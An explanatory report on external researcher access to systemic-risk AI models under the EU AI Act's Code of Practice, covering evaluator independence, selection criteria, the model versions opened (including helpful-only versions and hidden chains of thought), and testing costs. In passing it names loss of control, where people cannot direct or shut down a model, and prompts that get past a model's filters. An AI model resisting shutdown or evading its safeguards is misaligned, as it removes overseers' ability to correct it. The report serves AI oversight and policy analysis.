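# External researcher access to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk under the EU Code of Practice

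## The AI Act, the Code of Practice and testing after release

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots and coding assistants. A company can show that it meets those duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which the European Commission announced on 10 July 2025 in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Companies that sign the Code, the signatories, promise among other things to let independent outsiders test their models after release. They give these testers free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, and agree not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing, as long as the testers keep to certain conditions. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, oversees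 the arrangement.

### Which models carry systemic risk

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The extra duties apply only to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the current text of the classification rule, sets out two ways a model can qualify. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also decide that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

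Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. Regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with 400 billion parameters reaches the threshold at a little over 4 trillion tokens. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models in this class. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

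A provider can contest the presumption, but it must show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). One reason to expect such disputes is that the definition of high-impact capabilities is relative to the most advanced models, while the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. A model trained with 10^25 operations can therefore be well behind the best models and still fall under the presumption. The European Commission's *Recital 111* states that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and that benchmarks should supplement it. Releasing a model as open source does not exempt it from the additional obligations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

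### What Article 55 requires and what signing adds

Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols, including documented adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

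None of the four duties refers to outside testers. A provider could use only its own staff to "perform model evaluation" without contradicting the article's wording. The promise of outside access comes from the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to systemic-risk models. (The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all general-purpose models.) *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, written by nine independent authors including Samwald and Bengio, sets out ten commitments, each divided into measures. Measure 3.5 covers access for outsiders.

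Under Article 55(2) of the AI Act, a company that signs the Code "may rely on" it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a stronger benefit, a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators will assume that it complies with the Act. CSET overstated the Code's effect in July 2025 when it wrote that adhering to the Code also brings this presumption.

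EU legislators have since confirmed the weaker reading. In a recital to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they wrote that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and creates no duties of its own, but this one agrees with the operative text. Samwald and colleagues, who drafted the Code, likewise wrote in its opening objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

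If the Code carried a presumption of conformity, the AI Office would have to prove that a company following it had not complied with the Act. As things stand, following the Code only gives a signatory evidence in its favour. The AI Office could accept that a company gave evaluators everything in Measure 3.5 and still find its risk assessment inadequate under Article 55. A company that never signed does not break the Act merely by keeping outsiders away from its models, because Article 55(2) lets it satisfy the Commission by "alternative adequate means of compliance".

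In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission still offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to prove compliance. CSET had expected the Commission to adopt the Code through an implementing act, a binding executive measure. The Digital Omnibus removed that route, and the Commission now only assesses whether a code covers the Act's obligations and publishes the assessment.

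The commitment to researcher access may also be temporary, because providers can rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard replaces it. If the standard for systemic-risk models omits external testing after release, a company could follow the standard and gain a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not provide, for the duties the standard covers. It would then have much less reason to keep giving outside researchers access.

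### When the rules took effect

The duties applied a year before the AI Office could enforce them, so the dates are easy to confuse.

- 10 July 2025: the Commission published the Code.
- 1 August 2025: the Commission issued its opinion that the Code meets the requirements of the Act, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) reported.
- 2 August 2025: the duties in Article 55 began to apply.
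- 27 July 2026: the Digital Omnibus came into force. It postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but left the dates for general-purpose models alone.
- 2 August 2026: the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over new models.
- 2 August 2027: those powers extend to models that were already on the market when the duties began.

### The four risks every signatory must examine

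Measure 3.5 is part of a larger process. A signatory identifies the systemic risks its model could create, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It completes the full assessment before release and repeats it later if something undermines the result.

Samwald and colleagues specified four risks that every signatory has to include:

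- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model enables an attack or an accident, for instance by lowering the barriers to making a weapon.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by automating the search for vulnerabilities.
- Harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, particularly over long conversations in which people cannot detect the influence.

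Signatories must also look for further systemic risks, under the broad headings of public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They have more discretion over these risks, which affects outside researchers because the Code ties access to particular risks. For example, a sociologist might want to know whether a model discriminates against job applicants. Non-discrimination is on the list of examples that signatories draw upon, but it is not one of the four risks that every signatory must analyse. If the company concludes after a proper analysis that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, Measure 3.5 does not cover her study, and she has to use the public product. A biologist who tests whether the same model helps with pathogens does not face that obstacle, since no signatory can leave biological risk out of its analysis.

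### How Measure 3.5 works

Measure 3.5 covers post-market monitoring, which means watching a model from when a company places it on the market until its withdrawal. A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU. Measure 3.5 therefore does not yet apply to a model that a company has so far used only in-house, however capable it is.

Companies monitor their models mainly to learn whether a risk they judged acceptable might no longer be so, and whether they should update the Model Report, the document in which they justify that judgement to the AI Office. Signatories also promise "best efforts" to use monitoring to improve their forecasts of when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached.

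For these purposes, signatories gather information about a model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do) and effects. A company that uses the model in its own products, such as a chatbot, must also monitor it there.

The measure then lists eleven example methods. Seven gather information from other people: end-user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, bug bounties, community evaluations and public leaderboards, dialogue with affected groups, and support for scientific study in collaboration with academia, civil society, regulators or independent researchers. In the other four, the company gathers the information itself. It can monitor software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for patterns of use. It can also analyse logs in ways that preserve privacy, collect information about breaches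 of its usage rules, and inspect features that outsiders cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer.

None of the eleven methods is compulsory, since signatories only have to "take into account" the list. A company that considered every method, adopted four and recorded its reasons for rejecting the others could reasonably argue that it had met its commitment, provided that its monitoring as a whole was "appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk.

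Under a separate paragraph after the list, signatories "will provide an adequate number of independent external evaluators with adequate free access". Such an evaluator is, roughly, a person or organisation that does not depend on the company and is free from its control. The access covers the version on the market that is most capable with regard to the risk in question, its chain of thought if there is one, and the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, including, if one exists, a helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The one stated exception is for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model with regard to the same risk.

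A signatory with good monitoring of other kinds could cite the principle of proportionality in the Code's recitals to argue that a small number of evaluators is "adequate", but zero would be much harder to defend. The Code's next paragraph commits signatories to publish criteria for assessing applications from evaluators, which would serve little purpose if a company intended to reject them all. The drafters also wrote an exception for models that pose no more risk than their predecessors, which they would have had little need for if "adequate" could mean none.

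The remaining paragraphs apply once access begins. Signatories may use the evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk from the model. They may not train models on the test inputs or outputs without express permission. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who meet five conditions on their conduct.

### How this access differs from similar arrangements

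Companies already work with outsiders in several ways and might try to present one of these arrangements as the access described in Measure 3.5. Samwald and colleagues treat three of them separately.

| Arrangement | When it happens | How outsiders get in | What signatories commit to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access after release (Measure 3.5) | From release until withdrawal | They apply, and the company selects by published criteria | Free access for an adequate number of evaluators |
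| External evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | Before release, and in later full assessments | The company appoints them | Making sure that qualified outsiders carry out evaluations |
| Bug bounty (example method 4) | Whenever the company runs one | They enter under the programme's rules | Taking the method into account |
| Research collaboration (example method 8) | At any time after release | They agree a project with the company | Taking the method into account |

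External evaluation under Appendix 3.5 is the provision most easily confused with post-release access under Measure 3.5. Under the appendix, outside evaluators help the company decide whether its model is safe enough to release. They need significant expertise in the risk, proper information security and, if they will see confidential material, an agreement to protect it. They can get deeper access than Measure 3.5 specifies, including, where appropriate, the model's internal activations and raw outputs. They also get a computing budget and enough time, which the drafters suggest should be at least 20 business days in most cases. The company must include any available reports from them in its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows. It may go without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe or safer, or if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business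 days, and could not appoint anyone qualified.

Under Appendix 3.5, a company recruits outside evaluators for an assessment it must carry out anyway, whereas under Measure 3.5 outsiders can come forward on their own, perhaps with a question nobody at the company has thought to ask. Timing is a less reliable way to tell the two apart. Measure 3.5 covers testing after release, and Appendix 3.5 mostly covers testing before it. But a company must repeat the full assessment when, for example, new tools materially change what a released model can do. Outside evaluators may then have to return under the appendix to test a model already on the market, covering whatever parts of the earlier assessment no longer hold.

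A company could let the laboratory that tested its model before release keep its access afterwards, and nothing in the text prevents that laboratory from counting towards the "adequate number". But if the company admitted only laboratories it had appointed for pre-release testing and never published criteria for other applicants, it would break a separate promise in Measure 3.5.

Bug bounties pay people who report specific flaws, usually in the public version of a product. They appear twice in the chapter, as a monitoring method and, in Appendix 4.5, as a way to test the security of a company's public-facing systems. A bounty hunter who finds a prompt that gets past a model's filters has shown that the filters can fail, but has learned much less about what the model could do for a determined attacker with all the filters removed. To find that out, an evaluator needs the version with the fewest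 safeguards.

Research collaboration (example method 8) is the method closest in purpose to the access promise, and whether a programme counts as both depends on its details. If a company gives a university group free credits to study persuasion with its public model, it has used method 8 but has not yet done what the access paragraph requires. The group cannot see the hidden chain of thought or use the less restricted version, and other researchers had no chance to apply. The same project could count as both if the company had chosen the group through published criteria and given it all three kinds of access, as long as the group remained independent of the company.

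## Who counts as an independent external evaluator

Measure 3.5 reserves its free access for "independent external evaluators". In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues defined "independent external" as a person or organisation with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its subsidiaries or associates. The evaluator's conclusions and recommendations must also be free from the signatory's control, "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies".

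The same definition applies to the evaluators a company appoints under Appendix 3.5 before release, so a reading that would disqualify everyone the drafters plainly meant to include cannot be right.

### What the definition requires

The definition covers any "natural or legal person", so individuals can qualify as well as companies, universities and charities.

Most disputes will probably be about money. The glossary does not say how much an evaluator may receive from a signatory, and a strict reader might conclude that evaluators may receive nothing. But under Appendix 3.5, signatories give their pre-release evaluators computing budgets and engineering support, and the Code still treats those evaluators as independent. Measure 3.5 also gives evaluators free use of an expensive product. If accepting this access made them financially dependent, they would lose their right to it by using it.

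A more workable test is whether the evaluator could afford to lose the company's support. A firm that earns 5% of its income from a signatory could end the relationship, while one that earns 60% would have to dismiss staff if it did so. The glossary gives little guidance on cases in between.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes tests that are easier to apply. Under these tests, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. The letter concerns evaluators who work inside a company, but the AI Office could reasonably apply the same tests to evaluators who work from outside. It would still have to decide how much business is "significant".

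Operational dependence means the evaluator needs the company's staff, tools or premises to do its work. Some dependence is unavoidable, since Measure 3.5 lets companies provide access through their own interfaces and hardware. An evaluator that designs and runs its own tests through a company's interface should still count as independent, but one that only receives scores from tests the company's engineers wrote and ran should not.

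Management dependence is usually easier to spot. It exists when the company can appoint or remove the people who run the evaluator, for instance through a board seat or a block of voting shares.

The reference to subsidiaries and associates stops a company from funding an evaluator through a business it owns. The glossary does not define "associate", but accountants generally use the word for a business that a company influences significantly without controlling. Neither word obviously covers a signatory's parent company or its shareholders. For example, an evaluator might rely on grants from a foundation whose founder holds a large stake in the signatory. Under the literal wording, the evaluator would not depend on the signatory, even though it needs the goodwill of someone who gains when the signatory does well.

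A rival AI company's test team would also meet the definition, because it depends on a different company. It would have an interest in a bad result, but the definition covers only ties to the signatory. A signatory that wants to exclude competitors has to do so in its selection criteria.

The requirement of freedom from control applies to pressure that does not involve dependence, such as a contract that lets the company approve the final report. Its wording mentions conclusions and recommendations, but not the choice of questions. A company that dictated which benchmarks to run could therefore argue that the evaluator had reached its conclusions freely. This argument would be weak where the choice of benchmark largely determines the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommends that auditors define their own metrics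 instead of validating an approach the company has already picked.

The Code of Practice defines "including" in its glossary as introducing the minimum that a term requires. Contractual safeguards and a conflict-of-interest policy are therefore compulsory, and an evaluator with neither does not qualify as an independent external evaluator, even if no company has ever tried to influence it. An established laboratory will usually have both. An individual may well have neither, but a signatory can easily solve this by writing the safeguards into its access agreement and accepting a signed declaration of interests.

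Finally, the definition is in the present tense and has no rule about jobs the evaluator recently left or hopes to start. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. His criticism applies more strongly to the Code's definition, which has no employment check at all.

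### Qualifications and selection criteria

The glossary defines independence but not competence. Samwald and colleagues defined competence for pre-release evaluators in the appendices, but left each company to define it for post-release evaluators.

| | Before release (Appendix 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Required | Required |
| Expertise | Significant knowledge of the risk, plus skill and experience in evaluating models | Set by the company's published criteria |
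| Information security | Appropriate protocols, internal and external | Set by the company, and may differ by type of access |
| Confidentiality | An agreement, if the evaluator needs confidential commercial information | No stated requirement |
| Explaining the choice to the AI Office | Required in the Model Report | No stated requirement |

Appendix 3.4 adds some indications of expertise in an evaluation team. One is a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience. Another is having designed a method for evaluating the risk, if the method is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used. A third is three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is too new for that, equivalent experience from study or work in a neighbouring field. These indications apply to the team as a whole, so a biologist and a programmer could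 qualify together even if neither has the other's skills.

After release, signatories "will publish suitable criteria for assessing applications". The glossary does not define "suitable", but the recitals say that such words should be read in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A criterion serves this aim if it helps to find people who can test for a risk or if it keeps a dangerous model version secure, but not if it favours applicants who have written favourably about the company. A minimum number of publications is harder to judge because it would screen out some weak applicants but also people who learned to break models outside academia. The company would need a reason to think this trade-off worthwhile.

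The number of evaluators and the selection criteria may differ between the public version, its chain of thought and the least restricted version. This is sensible because the versions carry different risks. Someone testing the public version for manipulative behaviour can do little harm that an ordinary customer could not. A helpful-only version might give real help to someone making a weapon, so a company has good reason to ask who will use it and on what machines. A signatory could, for example, admit a hundred evaluators to the public version on light criteria and five to the helpful-only version after a security review.

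The same flexibility lets a company look generous overall while granting very little of the access researchers most need. "Adequate" should therefore apply to each kind of access separately, because a hundred people with access to the public version cannot replace one capable tester of the helpful-only version.

Measure 3.5 also sets no deadline for a decision, and it does not oblige the company to give reasons for a refusal, hear appeals or publish how many applicants it rejected. No regulator vets the applicants, whereas national regulators vet researchers who seek platform data under the Digital Services Act. A company could publish excellent criteria and still reject nearly everyone, and outsiders would be unable to tell whether the applicants were weak or the company was reluctant to grant access.

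### The AI Office's scoring proposal

The AI Office has started to make independence and qualification measurable. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited experts to a workshop on the standards that external evaluators should meet. The AI Office chose participants for their experience evaluating systemic-risk models, their published work on governing such models, or both. If members of its Network of Evaluators, whom it had recruited at workshops in 2024 and 2025, could show a focus on the topic, they only had to state their membership.

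The office selected 20 organisations for an online workshop on 15 July 2026, and experts from 19 attended, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026). At the workshop, the office proposed requirements for evaluators. It wants to develop and communicate all or part of a system for scoring them on qualification and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the risk being evaluated and the skills to test for it, and should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

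"Influence" is broader than the glossary's "dependence". A company can influence an evaluator who does not depend on it, for example by offering her a well-paid job. If the AI Office scores evaluators on influence, it could catch several of the cases that fall outside the literal definition.

Scoring also suits the subject, since financial ties come in degrees. But it still needs a cut-off, because the definition requires "no" dependence and a company has to know whether an applicant who scores six out of ten may be admitted as independent.

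The proposal received positive feedback along with questions and concerns. Participants suggested clarifications to the scoring system and to the criteria for financial and management independence. The office answered during the workshop and in a written report, which it published on 21 October 2026. It described the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

The work appears to have been designed mainly for evaluations under Appendix 3.5. The June call was about organisations that evaluate models "when engaged by GPAI model providers", which describes the appendix better than Measure 3.5. But the call introduced this situation with "particularly", so it did not exclude others, and the Commission's October summary refers to the Code in general without distinguishing the two kinds of evaluator.

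The independence scores should matter for Measure 3.5 in any case, because both provisions use the same definition. A company would struggle to defend admitting someone after release if the AI Office would have scored that person as dependent before release. This reasoning does not extend to the qualification scores, because the drafters chose to let each signatory set its own qualification requirements after release. A company that copied the full pre-release standard could exclude the newcomers who benefit most from an open application process.

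The AI Office is still working on the criteria for evaluators. In another European Commission *Call for participants*, dated 27 November 2026, it announced a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company. It treated the July criteria as a baseline and asked what to add. It asked whether public qualification tiers for embedded evaluators would be useful, who could grade the evaluators, and how to credit work that confidentiality agreements keep secret. It also raised the rotation of individual evaluators and cooling-off periods, which are waiting times between working for a company and evaluating it. The definition doesn't cover past or future jobs, and these rules would address that gap if the office extended them to evaluators under Measure 3.5.

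### Six applicants

A doctoral student at a public university may want to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks. If the university pays her, she is independent of the company, and the university's conflict-of-interest policy and a fair access agreement can supply the formal safeguards. If the company pays her stipend through a fellowship, she depends on it for her living and does not qualify. A job offer from the company is a less clear case, because she has a reason to please the company but does not yet depend on it. The safest course is for her to disclose the offer and for the company either to wait until she has turned it down or to let somebody else lead the tests. Appendix 3.4 accepts research experience equivalent to a doctorate even before a model's release, so a company that insisted on a completed degree after release would need to justify it.

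When a provider funds a university laboratory, the definition is better applied to the people who will do the testing than to the university, although the university is normally the legal person. The recitals call for interpretation according to purpose, and the money might affect the testers' judgement. A grant of €500,000 may be a tiny share of the university's budget and still pay every salary in the laboratory, which would nonetheless qualify if the definition were read literally. On the better reading, a laboratory that could not survive without the provider's grant does not qualify. A small, unrestricted gift for a conference would not disqualify a laboratory, though it should disclose the gift.

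The next case is a firm that the provider paid for an earlier evaluation. Work that is finished and paid for does not make the firm dependent on the provider now, and excluding every such firm would remove many of the people with the most relevant experience. The firm's independence depends on how much business it still expects from the provider. If the provider is its largest client and the two are discussing a new contract, the firm has much to lose from a hostile report. If it has a dozen clients and sells little to this provider, it can probably count as independent. The provider could also avoid the argument by choosing another evaluator for this kind of access.

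A government AI security institute normally qualifies easily as independent because it has public funding and its own management. It should also have the necessary expertise. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute describes guidance agreed between institutes that includes recommendations for third-party evaluators, for example on how to draw out a model's capabilities. An institute may face political pressure to please an important employer or investor, but the definition covers only control by the signatory. Staff on loan from the signatory would be a more direct problem, and the institute should keep them away from the tests.

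A journalist can also be independent, and the glossary does not restrict evaluators to scientists, but it is less clear whether she counts as an evaluator. The access exists to support monitoring of systemic risk, so a reporter who systematically tests whether a model manipulates people over long conversations has a reasonable claim, while one who wants shocking quotations from an unfiltered model does not. She may lack the technical skills that a company's criteria require, but she could apply with a researcher. Her employer's finances may also matter, because some publishers license their archives to AI companies. A newspaper that relied on such a deal to stay in business would have to declare that dependence.

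The definition has no residence requirement, so a researcher in Nairobi or São Paulo qualifies on the same terms as one in Berlin. The systemic risks of a model sold in the EU can appear anywhere. A signatory might still restrict access to the helpful-only version by location, citing export rules or the difficulty of checking security abroad. These reasons can be genuine, but they are much weaker for the public version, which people outside the EU may already be using as customers.

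### When companies choose their own examiners

The company decides which evaluators to admit, however strict the definition is. An evaluator who hopes to test the company's next model therefore has a reason to judge the current one leniently, even if the company pays them nothing. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who decides to write a favourable report because he fears that a less than glowing one would lose him a job offer and future invitations. He argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the influence of future access on current evaluations. The Code's definition cannot either, because everyone who tests a closed model depends on its owner for access to the next one.

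In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the backgrounds of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations and found common donors and staff who had moved between the organisations and the industry. Guidelight's chief executive, for example, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. These ties show that companies have opportunities to influence evaluators, but they are weak evidence that any particular report was too favourable. A former employee may also know better than most people where a company's problems are.

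Outsiders cannot easily establish how often evaluators soften their findings. Brundage and colleagues observed that companies usually grant non-public access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Published information seldom reveals whether someone toned down or withheld a negative finding. The absence of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that the practice is rare, though it may still be uncommon.

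Companies can fairly reply that somebody must screen people before they get a model with its safeguards removed, and that the company knows the model and its security best. This justifies checks on identity, competence and security, but not letting the company choose among the applicants who pass. An outside body could make that choice.

Several groups have proposed such a body or a similar one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now run the tests themselves or select the vendors who do. Brundage and colleagues recommended an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They also recommended standard terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, compulsory disclosure of financial relationships,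 and cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and audit work in either direction. Three of the Code's drafters, Anderljung, Bengio and Reuel, are among Brundage's many co-authors, though authorship did not imply agreement with every claim. Several other co-authors work for evaluation organisations, which would gain business from more auditing but would also be subject to the stricter rules.

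An accrediting body might favour large, established evaluators or set standards that suit the industry. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. These risks are a reason to keep a route open under Measure 3.5 for unaccredited applicants with unusual questions.

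Defenders of the present arrangement can also point to features of Measure 3.5 that ordinary paid auditing lacks. The company does not have to pay the evaluators, so it has no fee to withhold. People can apply without an invitation. The promise not to retaliate should stop a company from cutting off an evaluator for publishing, although it would be much harder to prove that choosing someone else for the next model was retaliation. And if several evaluators test the same model, a lenient report may stand out beside the others. This last protection depends on the mix of evaluators, because laboratories that all want to be invited back may all write lenient reports.

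Competition for evaluators could also help them stay independent. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. An evaluator with many other sources of work has less to fear from displeasing one company, unless those sources are the same few companies.

The Commission can select independent experts for its own evaluations instead of relying on evaluators chosen by companies. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how it selects them and how providers must give access. This allows the Commission to check a result it distrusts, but it does not help an outside researcher whose application a company has refused.

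For that researcher, the most useful protection under the existing text may be the company's records. Signatories promise to record the key decisions in their risk assessment and to show them to the AI Office on request. Post-market monitoring is part of that assessment, so the office could reasonably ask for every application, the decision on it and the criterion behind each refusal. If applicants with critical publications were refused far more often than others with similar qualifications, the office would have good reason to ask the company why.

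## What adequate free access includes, and who pays

Once a signatory accepts an evaluator, Measure 3.5 entitles the evaluator to "adequate free access". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists the model versions the signatory must give access to and the technical means it may use to do so. The glossary defines neither "adequate" nor "free", so most disputes will probably be about how much testing a signatory must allow and which costs it must bear.

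### The versions a company must open

The company must give researchers access to the version on the market that is most capable "with regard to the systemic risk". One model usually exists in several versions, with different tools, safeguards or specialised training, so the right version depends on the risk. If a company sells a coding agent and a voice assistant built on the same model, someone testing cyberattack risk should get the coding agent, while someone studying manipulation may need the voice assistant.

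Adequate access also depends on the model's settings. Many models solve harder problems when they can reason for longer, and companies often charge more for this. An evaluator who gets only the cheaper default is not really testing the most capable version. A version sold only to vetted customers, such as security firms, also counts as available on the market, because the AI Act's definition covers any commercial supply for use in the EU.

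Model updates can interrupt a study. An evaluator who started in March can ask for a better version released in May, but she still needs the old one to finish her work, as does anyone who wants to check her results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that independent replication depends on sustained access to the same model after newer ones supersede it. Measure 3.5 does not guarantee this access, although access that ends halfway through a test would be hard to call adequate.

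Evaluators also get the version's chains of thought, "if available". "Available" is better read as meaning that the model produces a chain of thought at all, even if the company hides it from customers. Otherwise the promise would add nothing, since evaluators can already read whatever customers can. A summary of the reasoning, which some companies show their users, would not be enough, because the promise covers the chains of thought themselves. Charnock and colleagues point out that when a model fails a dangerous task, the raw reasoning can help an evaluator tell a refusal from a lack of ability.

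The same access extends to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards and, as available, its chains of thought.

### Four routes to the model

A signatory may provide access in any of four ways, "as appropriate".

The simplest form of access is an API, which lets the evaluator's software send prompts to the company's servers and receive answers. It suits large automated tests, and the company keeps control of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network.

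The next route, "on-premise access (including transport)", can be read in two ways, and the company pays for transport in both. If the premises are the company's offices, the company presumably has to pay for the evaluator's journey. But in software, "on-premise" usually means that a product runs at the customer's site, in which case the company would have to get the model to the evaluator.

A company can also lend the evaluator hardware, such as a locked-down server, which lets it control the machine while she works elsewhere.

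Finally, a company can publish the weights for anyone to download. This gives evaluators the deepest access, but they have to find their own computing power. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, so an evaluator would need at least ten processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. A well-equipped university laboratory might manage this, but a journalist or a doctoral student probably could not. Publishing the weights is a permitted route, so the company can reasonably argue that it has done enough. But access arguably isn't adequate for an evaluator who cannot run the model, particularly if the company already hosts it for paying customers.

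The words "as appropriate" somewhat limit the company's choice. A company that sells its public version to millions of people over the internet would struggle to justify making a researcher in Nairobi fly to San Francisco to test it. The company could more easily justify that requirement for a version that could help someone make a weapon.

### Free of charge or free of obstacles

"Free access" can mean access at no charge or access without obstruction. Measure 3.5 makes more sense if the phrase means no charge. Companies may select evaluators and impose security measures, so the drafters did not promise unobstructed access. They also let smaller companies ask the AI Office for "support or resources" to comply, which suggests they expected the measure to cost money.

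Obstacles still matter because the free access must be "adequate". A company may cap the free allowance and charge for anything beyond it, provided that an evaluator can test the risk properly within the cap.

Evaluators may face charges less obvious than a price per token. A company might make them pay upfront and claim the money back, which would exclude many students. It might also require an expensive security certificate. That could be reasonable for access to a model without safeguards, but for the public version it would amount to an entry fee.

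### What a test costs

Suppose an evaluator has 500 tasks and runs each ten times, because a model's answers vary between runs. If each run uses 200,000 tokens, the whole test uses one billion. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the test costs $10,000.

In practice, companies usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Newer models have since surpassed it, but the calculation is the same. If the model reads 800 million tokens and writes 200 million, the test costs $4,000 plus $5,000, or $9,000.

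Tests of agents, which work through a task in many steps, can cost far more because the model normally processes the whole transcript again at each step. A run of 50 steps that each add 4,000 tokens produces a 200,000-token transcript, but the model reprocesses 4.9 million tokens along the way. Over 5,000 runs, this adds 24.5 billion input tokens, or $122,500 at the same price. Companies often discount repeated text, and at a tenth of the normal price the extra cost falls to $12,250. An allowance that comfortably covers a question-and-answer test may run out early in a test of agents.

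Some companies offered research credits before the Code existed, but these are often too small for work on this scale. Anthropic has given credits to outside researchers working on AI safety, and OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 in 2025. At $10 per million tokens, $1,000 pays for one run of each of the 500 tasks, and one run per task is too few to separate a stable result from luck.

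Even when access to the model is free, the evaluator has to fund the rest of the evaluation. Two researchers working for 20 business days at €500 a day each cost €20,000, about twice as much as the tokens in the simple example. A cyber test needs virtual machines for the model to attack. A biology test needs experts to judge the answers, and a persuasion study needs paid participants. Evaluators often use a second model to grade the first, and if it belongs to another company, that company has not promised them free access for this purpose.

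The Code does not specify who should pay for any of this. Researchers paid by the signatory could lose their independence, so there is a good reason for the commitment to cover only access. As a result, Measure 3.5 mostly helps people who already have a salary or a grant. Bak-Coleman argues that many established evaluation organisations have grown with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in existential risk. The AI Evaluator Forum calls for funding mechanisms that assure evaluators of continued support even when their conclusions are unflattering to the company. Public research funders could provide this support, which would also allow evaluators to study a wider range of questions.

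### How far inside the model evaluators can look

Charnock and colleagues sort model access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals and some control over the model. For example, the evaluator may see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, or fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the system, including its activations (the values inside the network as it processes text) and gradients (which show how small changes to the network would alter the output).

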